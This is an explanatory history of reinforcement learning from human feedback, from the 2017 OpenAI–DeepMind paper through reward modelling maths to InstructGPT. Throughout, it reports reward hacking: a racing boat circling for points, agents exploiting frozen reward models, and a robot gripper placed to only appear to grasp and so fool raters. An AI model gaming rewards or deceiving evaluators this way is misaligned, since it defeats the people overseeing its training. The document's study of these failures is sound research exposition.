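# The origins of reinforcement learning from human feedback and its spread among AI developers

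## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system to produce what people prefer. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and mark the better one, a second system learns to predict those choices, and the first system then learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. In a joint paper of June 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind showed that this could work with modern neural networks, on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and other developers adopted it too. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) attributes the method's fame to the release of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

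It is an open question whether collaboration, rivalry or the state of the field produced reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two laboratories did the work together and published it for anyone to use, but laboratories were also competing to build the most capable systems. The field may also have reached a point by 2017 where somebody was bound to build it, in which case it matters little whose names are on the paper. The answer depends on what counts as "the method", because some parts are older than others. In the joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write that others had considered the basic approach before them. Their stated contribution is making it work at a much larger scale.

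### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to act in ways that raise a numerical score. A program learning chess, for example, receives the position on the board at each turn and picks a move. Its policy is, in effect, the rule that determines which move it picks in any position. When the game ends, a few lines of code check which king is in checkmate and issue a reward, say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward function is the rule that turns events into that number. Over many games, training adjusts the policy so that moves that tended to lead to high rewards become more likely. In other tasks, a reward may arrive at every step, and the goal is then to raise the sum, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

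Chess suits this kind of training because playing well is complicated but checking who won is easy. Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, drew that contrast in a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). A script can score millions of games of chess or Go, but it can't score a conversation, or the work of a personal assistant who ought to arrange someone's diary without passing their private information to their boss. Amodei argued that a programmer who tries to write down everything that makes such work good will take a very long time and probably make a mistake, while a short reward function cannot hold enough information to describe the goal. Christiano and colleagues give a physical example of the same problem, a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be some function of its sensor readings, and it is not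 clear which function.

Amodei used a boat race to illustrate what goes wrong. OpenAI had been training an agent (a system that acts in an environment) on a racing game. The aim was to get round the course as fast as possible, but the game gave points only for hitting targets, and the researchers could not change the scoring. A small lagoon off to one side was full of targets, which also gave the boat a burst of speed. The agent circled in the lagoon and never finished the race. Amodei said that in one sense this should surprise nobody, because circling earned the most points.

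OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes how the boat knocked over the same three targets again and again, timing its circle to return just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the track, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly here. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and this was presumably close enough for human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. DeepMind (2020) later described the points along the route as a "shaping" reward, which is meant to help an agent towards the real goal but in this game changed which policy was best. This kind of failure is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei was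 worried by how hard it is to predict. A small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and no one can tell which behaviour will result just by reading the reward function.

By 2017 this had become a practical obstacle as well as a safety worry. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), notes on a discussion that July, Amodei divides intelligence into predicting, acting and having complex goals. He says most research had gone into the first two because so many hard problems, such as recognising handwriting and winning at Go, had goals that were simple to state. Christiano and colleagues likewise note that RL's recent successes had come where the reward was well specified. This gives some support to the view that the method was likely to emerge around that time, since anyone who wanted RL to do useful work outside games was going to face the problem of having no reward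 function, though they might have solved it differently.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback estimates the reward function from people's judgements instead of requiring someone to write it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced its joint paper with DeepMind, describes the aim as removing the need for humans to write goal functions. Jan Leike, one of the DeepMind researchers on the paper, described the method as a three-part process in an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

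1. People compare outputs. A person sees two of them, which in 2017 meant two short video clips, and says which is better or that they are about the same. One such judgement is a preference comparison.
2. A reward model learns to predict the choices. This is a neural network that gives every output a score, and training adjusts it until the outputs that people preferred tend to get the higher scores. (The 2017 paper calls it a reward predictor.)
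3. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, exactly as it would have trained it to raise the score in a game.

The second step needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The common one, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

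$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95 percent. Only differences between scores matter, so comparisons are enough to fit the model, and nobody has to rate a backflip on a scale of one to ten.

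The reward model is needed because people can't give all the rewards themselves. Christiano and colleagues point out that RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person watch all of it would be too expensive. The reward model replaces human judgment nearly all the time, and people only have to supply enough comparisons to keep it accurate.

In the boat race, the method would have had a person compare a clip of the boat circling in the lagoon with a clip of it heading down the course. They would have picked the second, and after a number of such choices, circling would no longer have earned a high reward. OpenAI suggested much the same in its post on the race, published six months before the joint paper, saying that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles.

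The post also lists a different remedy, learning from demonstrations, in which people perform the task and the system learns to copy them. This would have fixed the boat race too, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from the demonstrations what reward the person seems to be pursuing and then trains an agent on that reward. Both techniques need somebody who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues had in mind tasks that nobody can do, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce, and recognising it is all they need to do to make comparisons. Leike gave the example of a simulated robot that the researchers had taught to do a backflip. He said that ranking clips of its attempts is a lot easier than doing a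 backflip yourself.

### The method in language models, and two meanings of its name

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text well but is bad at answering questions. Lambert demonstrates this by giving the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

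The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. It is the language-model counterpart of learning from demonstrations. RLHF usually comes next. In RL terms, the language model is the policy, and each choice of the next word is an action. People compare whole answers to the same prompt. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model, word by word, towards one given answer, while RLHF works on complete answers and also teaches the model which kinds to avoid. The RL stage normally includes a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

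RLHF is now only one part of this later training, and most of what is new in it comes from other methods. Lambert's 2026 edition describes RLHF alongside supervised fine-tuning and a more recent kind of RL that uses verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a passed test or a correct final answer. As in the chess example, these rewards work where a script can check whether the system succeeded. RLHF is still used for qualities that no script can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

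People now use the term more loosely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* keeps to the strict meaning and lists two critical components, a reward model and RL fine-tuning against it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter called "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" that also covers direct preference optimization (DPO) and AI feedback. DPO trains a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. With AI feedback, a model makes the judgements instead of a person. Lambert notes that in everyday use RLHF has become a synonym for several overlapping approaches, though he treats it as one member of a larger family.

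The definition of RLHF determines which companies count as having adopted it. A company that trains only with DPO uses human preferences but no reinforcement learning, and one that relies on AI feedback may have dropped most of its human raters. In the strict sense, RLHF is reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human judgements. "Preference-based training" is a clearer name for the wider class that also includes DPO and training on AI feedback.

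### Two laboratories and a list of problems

In July 2017 OpenAI was a San Francisco nonprofit of about 55 people, founded about eighteen months earlier by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a few others. Amodei told Wiblin that the main donors were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz. The safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks.

DeepMind, in London, was older and belonged to Google, which bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Business Insider. Google DeepMind, formed by DeepMind's later merger with Google Brain, dates its start to 2010. DeepMind also had a safety group. Business Insider names three researchers hired into the group (Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega) but could not establish when it had formed.

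Amodei thought the two organizations were very similar. He said both took safety seriously and both focused on RL and on agents that learn across many environments, a focus that probably set them apart from other institutions. This similarity is consistent with more than one account of the method's origin, since it made the two safety teams obvious partners but also meant their employers were trying to build the same thing.

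The problems that the teams took on together were already in print. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, and the rest at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. None was at DeepMind. They explained each problem through an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

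- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may try out ways of mopping, but should never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
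- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Other researchers soon began using the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments, took its side-effects problem from the 2016 paper and its reward-gaming problem from the post about the boat race. The two RL algorithms tested there learned to raise the visible reward quite well but failed the problems in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* calls this failure expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling such problems.

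RLHF addresses reward hacking and scalable oversight. Amodei described it that way to Wiblin, adding that it by no means solved all safety problems. RLHF is more closely connected to oversight. In an interview with Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, he said that nobody would want a cleaning robot that asked a question every two minutes. He said the robot needed a proxy that took less human effort and predicted whether a human is happy, which is a fair description of a reward model.

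The oversight section of *Concrete Problems* considers an agent that sees its true reward only a small fraction of the time. The first approach it lists is to train a model to predict the reward and use the predictions the rest of the time. It cites an earlier study that had done a version of this with direct human feedback. So a good part of the idea was public a year before the joint paper, in work by people at four institutions. Two of them, Amodei and Christiano, went on to write the joint paper with DeepMind's researchers. The earlier publication counts against crediting the collaboration with the idea itself, though the collaboration may still deserve the credit for making it work.

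The 2016 proposal also differed from the work that followed because its agent would learn from occasional numerical rewards, not comparisons. Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward function may be open to hacking if it gives absurdly high scores to some unusual kind of behaviour. As a first experiment, they suggested teaching an agent to play Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals. Atari games were among the tasks that the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers chose for their joint paper.

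## What the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind paper did

Christiano and colleagues ran a version of the Atari experiment that the 2016 safety paper had proposed, but they replaced numerical rewards with comparisons because they found that people could compare two clips much more consistently than they could score one. Their agents learned to play Atari games without access to the points and to control simulated robots without the usual reward. The agents' only information about the goal came from people choosing between short videos or, in control runs, from a program that stood in for people.

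### Three processes at once

The three steps of the method ran in parallel. While an RL algorithm trained the policy to get higher scores from the reward model, the system kept sending a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and refitting the reward model to the answers collected so far.

Because all this happened at the same time, the reward function kept changing while the policy was still learning from it, whereas in ordinary RL it stays fixed. The researchers therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which others had used successfully on problems of this kind. These algorithms shift the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. The researchers used A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots, mostly with standard settings.

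Each clip lasted one to two seconds. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, shows the screen that raters used. It had two clips side by side and four buttons labelled "left is better", "right is better", "it's a tie" and "can't tell". The system recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pair if the rater couldn't tell. The researchers asked raters in writing to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, ignoring whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level.

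The researchers chose the clip length by timing raters, who needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips. For longer clips, the time raters took grew roughly in proportion to the length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

They also tried to choose informative questions to ask people. The system trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores to get the reward. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. When the models already agree, a person's answer will probably not change them much.

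In the Atari runs, the first 500 comparisons were between clips of an untrained agent acting at random. The reward model learned from these before the policy began training. Requests for comparisons then became steadily less frequent but continued throughout training.

### How comparisons become rewards

The reward model gives a score to each moment of behaviour, but people judge whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by adding up the scores within each clip and applying the Bradley–Terry model to the totals. Call the two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and let $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ be the reward model's score for what the agent observed and did at step $t$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

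$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players. Just as the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other, the difference between two clips' total rewards gives an estimate of how likely a person is to choose one over the other.

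Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{D} \Big( y \ln p + (1 - y) \ln (1 - p) \Big)$$

The sum runs over $D$, the database of comparisons. For each pair, $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $y$ is the person's answer: 1 if they chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. When the person chose one clip, the loss for that pair is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability for that clip.

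For example, suppose the scores add up to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 73 percent. Because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, the researchers adjusted this figure by assuming that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same two laboratories, gives the adjusted probability as $0.9\hat{P} + 0.05$, which brings 73 percent down to about 71 percent. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.35. If they pick the second, it is about 1.23, and training changes the reward model more.

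The adjustment matters most when the reward model makes a confident prediction and the person presses the wrong button. If the predicted totals were 10 and 0, one click for the worse clip would produce a loss of 10 without the adjustment, and training could distort the model to fit that mistake. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3. The assumed error rate was roughly realistic. Half of all random answers are right, so 10 percent random answers means 5 percent wrong ones, and Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 percent in their experiments with people.

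The reward model learns to score single steps from people's judgements of whole clips, which don't identify the moment that made one clip better. If people keep preferring clips of Pong in which the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, the model can fit their choices only by giving those moments high scores.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the reward it contains, which is doubtful. In a car race, most people would prefer a clip of a car speeding towards the finish to one of a car parked backwards on the grass, even though neither contains a win. In a published review for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer suspected that people respond to something more like the long-term value of a situation. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested an alternative based on regret, roughly how far the behaviour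 in a clip falls short of the best available. The resulting policies tended to perform better.

### Tests on tasks with a known reward

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. On each task, they compared training on people's choices between clips, training on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and ordinary RL on the true reward. They aimed to do nearly as well as ordinary RL, not to outperform it.

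The researchers also removed clues about the goal from the tasks. For example, an episode with a simulated robot normally ends when the robot falls over, and an agent could learn from this alone that falling is bad. They removed these early endings, and in the games they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score.

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one, a robot had to hop to the right, and in another an arm had to reach a target. People made 700 comparisons per task, taking three to five seconds on each. Most of the raters were contractors who had never seen the tasks or the algorithm. With these comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. A comparison from a person was as useful as one from the program on some tasks, but as little as half as useful on others.

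Feedback from people worked much better than feedback from the program on one task, which involved a walking robot called Ant. The researchers think this was because they had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

The instructions were often this specific. For the hopping robot, raters had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use height only as a tiebreaker. The researchers had already defined the goal, and the raters only had to apply it. So these results are good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal to an agent, but little evidence of what happens when raters disagree about what is good, as people judging a chatbot's answers might.

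On the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 comparisons from the program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This was strange because the program's answers contained no information that wasn't in the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that typically leads to high reward, which may help the agent learn. A second NIPS reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues mention two mundane possibilities, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and a training setting that encourages exploration.

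The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers asked contractors to play a game for five minutes before judging it, and collected 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games, comparisons from people worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number from the program, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer comparisons from the program. Ibarz and colleagues later listed the 2017 system's scores on six of the games next to those of their own system, which used a different RL algorithm, DQN. All the scores below appear to come from runs in which the program made the comparisons.

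| Game | 2017 system, 3,300 comparisons | 2017 system, 5,500 comparisons | 2018 system (DQN), 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 comparisons from the program matched or nearly matched ordinary RL. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never caught up.

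In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent exploring at random rarely does. Ordinary RL with A2C therefore learned little, and comparisons from the program did not help, as the zeros in the table show. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and Leike and colleagues describe the performance of the agent trained on their choices as superhuman. However, Christiano and colleagues note that DQN does about as well from the game's score, so human feedback made up for a weakness in A2C that a different algorithm would also have overcome.

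Rewarding progress can also backfire. In the follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, the human raters for Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

The clearest failure with human raters was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With comparisons from the program, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary RL, but with comparisons from people it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues similarly found that, in their version, human feedback on short stretches of play did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Leike and colleagues write that the system did not work at all in Qbert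 and Breakout, which is harsher than the 2017 paper's account of Breakout.

Each human-feedback curve also comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. RL results can vary a lot between runs, so small differences between the results from human feedback and those from the program's feedback may be due to chance. For two of the robot tasks, one of the authors gave the feedback because time was short.

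### Behaviours that had no reward

The researchers also taught their agents three behaviours that the tasks' own rewards did not cover. In the best known, the hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. Another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

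There was no true reward to measure these behaviours against, so the evidence is a set of videos. The authors gave all of the feedback themselves. Leike and colleagues use the backflip as an example of what half an hour of feedback from a non-expert can achieve, but the paper does not support that, because its authors were experts who knew exactly what the algorithm needed.

OpenAI's announcement of the work includes a hand-written reward for the backflip, although Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how anyone would design one for such behaviours. The reward combines backward rotation with height and a couple of other quantities in a few lines of code, which took the researchers two hours to write. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained with human feedback. Human feedback was therefore quicker and gave a better result on this task, but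 it was not the only way to produce a backflip.

An independent reproduction of the OpenAI and DeepMind system, available on GitHub, repeated the experiment of driving alongside other cars in Enduro. It used human comparisons and a version of the game with constant weather. The experiment took about two and a half hours. Its author suggests that the reward model may simply have memorised examples, because a person gives enough answers to cover nearly every position the car can have on the track. A reward model for a harder task would have to generalise to situations that no person had judged.

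### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In these tests, the comparisons came from the program.

In one test, the researchers trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary so much in size that exact totals are hard to predict, whereas with comparisons the model only has to predict which total is larger. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. In another test, on the robot tasks only, the researchers replaced clips with single frames and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

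The paper's method of choosing questions, which was to pick the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most, worked worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it was no better than random choice and slowed training down, and the GitHub reproduction also worked with a single reward model and random pairs. The reproduction's author suggests that the method may do poorly because the pairs with the most disagreement tend to be odd cases, so people answer too few questions about ordinary ones. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites recent work that still uses disagreement among reward models to select comparisons.

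The most important test changed when people gave feedback. The researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, using an untrained agent's behavior, and then trained the policy without collecting more. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned not to lose points but had not learned to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

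Leike and colleagues explain this as reward hacking. As the policy changes, the agent reaches situations unlike any that people have judged, where the reward model's predictions may be wrong. If the model overestimates the reward for some behaviour, training pushes the policy towards that behaviour, and nobody is there to correct it. In the full system, a person would soon have seen clips of the endless rally and could have preferred a clip in which the agent scored. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

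The follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues supports this. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. On three of nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. They found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. The frozen models had already seen thousands of comparisons, so a lack of data alone didn't explain the failures. A policy that trains against a fixed reward model for long enough may find its mistakes, however good the model was at the start. When feedback continued, scores sometimes dropped for a while, but reward hacking persisted only when feedback had stopped.

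Continued feedback does not help if people misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters watching the video preferred these clips, and the reward model learned their preference correctly. More comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because they could see what had gone wrong. A similar fix would be harder for a task in which the researchers could not tell good work from bad either.

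### Costs, and what was new

The experiments were cheap. In a footnote to the arXiv version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run, excluding their own time. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. Some 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little, since the computing cost nearly as much as the human labor.

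Christiano and colleagues gave two figures for how much of the agents' behaviour people had to review. The figure is less than 1 percent in the arXiv abstract and the conference paper, but about 0.1 percent in the abstract on the conference's website. The higher figure is safer for the Atari games, where 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the 50 million that the agent took.

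Researchers had used human comparisons and learned rewards before 2017. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as academic work from 2012 and 2014. That work used simpler tasks, with about four degrees of freedom or small sets of discrete options, and reward functions built from features that the researchers chose by hand. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents worked directly from the screen. The earlier researchers had asked people to judge whole attempts at a task. By switching to short clips, the 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human effort.

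Two of the three NIPS reviewers questioned how much was new. One described the method as a trivial extension of earlier ones. The other thought the paper interesting and technically sound, but was less enthusiastic if its main contribution was to add a neural network and harder tasks. The third called the problem important and expected the paper to attract a lot of attention. The system needed little new code, which gives the two critics some support. In the version OpenAI released for other researchers, described in its *Gathering human feedback*, the reward model and the web page for raters took fewer than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the agents.

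But a small change to a method can make it work on problems it couldn't handle before. The new contribution Christiano and colleagues claimed was evidence that learning from human preferences could work, at an affordable cost, on the most advanced RL systems of the time.

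## From video games to ChatGPT, 2017–2022

Christiano wanted to move from games and robots to text almost immediately. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in January 2023, he writes that he meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. OpenAI published its first such version in September 2019 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then the project had changed leaders several times, and the researchers had changed how they collected feedback and computed the reward.

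### Who led the work

Christiano had first written about the idea in 2015. Most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human evaluations were too expensive to use for training AI. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with feedback from a program, just to show that a practical amount was enough. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

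In mid-2017 Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype for text. It used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the kind of neural network that language models relied on before the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano doesn't say why, but a plausible reason is that the language models were too weak. RL can only reinforce good answers that a model already produces sometimes, and a 2017 LSTM probably produced few. If so, anyone attempting this would have had to wait for better language models.

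Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team finished its first RLHF project the following year. It had to build a lot of infrastructure for these models because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2.

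Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. The team published a follow-up in 2020 that, in Christiano's words, polished the result until it seemed "production-ready". Some members then began applying it in production. Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over from him. Lowe and Leike were the team leads for the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the family of models that preceded ChatGPT.

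Christiano saw RLHF as the simplest of a family of methods. He expected people to have trouble judging the work of more capable systems and was more interested in techniques that might help, such as having AI systems assist the human judges. But these techniques also learn from expensive feedback, so he thought someone had to get the basic version working first.

### How the method works on a language model

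*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on answers written by people. The fine-tuned model then generated several answers to each prompt in a larger set, and people ranked them. OpenAI used comparisons from these rankings to train a reward model, then trained the fine-tuned model against it with RL.

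The 2017 experiments had no equivalent of supervised fine-tuning, and people initially compared clips of an agent acting at random. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches a language model to imitate good answers, so people can usually compare sensible attempts from the start.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. This number is the model's score for a whole answer to a prompt, whereas the 2017 version scored every step and added up the results. OpenAI trained the new reward models with the same cross-entropy loss as in 2017, but without the allowance for people who answer at random.

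For the RL stage, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO). John Schulman, Radford and three others had introduced this algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It modifies TRPO, which had trained the simulated robots. Both algorithms have to deal with the fact that a batch of samples is only a good guide to small changes in the policy. Without a constraint, maximising the estimated improvement would change the policy far too much in one go. PPO therefore maximises

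$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

The advantage, $A_t$, estimates how much better an action turned out than expected. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint.

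For example, suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a model chose a word it had given a probability of 10 percent. If the answer turned out better than expected, raising the word's probability increases $L$ until the probability reaches 12 percent. Raising it further doesn't increase $L$ until the model has written a new batch of answers.

PPO limits each update, but thousands of small updates can still take a model a long way. The KL penalty limits the total distance. Instead of the reward model's score alone, the policy learns to maximise

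$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the answer is $y$, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the model in training is to write this answer with how likely the starting model was. The weight of the penalty is $\beta$. The logarithm of this fraction, averaged over answers from the model in training, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

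Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and there are two possible answers to the same prompt. The first answer gets 2.0 from the reward model, but its log-ratio is 8, so the language model is now about 3,000 times more likely to write it than at the start. Subtracting the penalty of 0.8 leaves 1.2. The second answer gets only 1.5, but its log-ratio is 1, so the penalty is 0.1 and the total is 1.4. Training therefore favours the second answer. With a weight of 0.05, it would favour the first, because the totals would be 1.6 and 1.45.

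The penalty makes sense because the reward model learned only from answers that people compared, and most of these came from models close to the starting one. If the starting model would almost never have written an answer, a high score for it may well be a mistake.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty into OpenAI's version of the method. They took it from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, so this part did not originate in the OpenAI–DeepMind collaboration. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps a model's outputs varied. They give a formula for the ideal result of training with it:

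$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. With a weight of 0.1, every extra tenth of a point makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. In theory, this kind of training only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give.

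### First results on text, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They had it continue passages from books in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. They also had it summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the discussion site Reddit.

The data-labeling company Scale AI supplied the labelers who judged the outputs. They saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, because reading a long article just to compare two summaries would have been wasteful. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but labelers' standards drifted as the model changed. Even choosing the best of four was hard. Two authors picked the same output about 60 percent of the time, and an author and a labeler agreed only about 40 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 25 percent.

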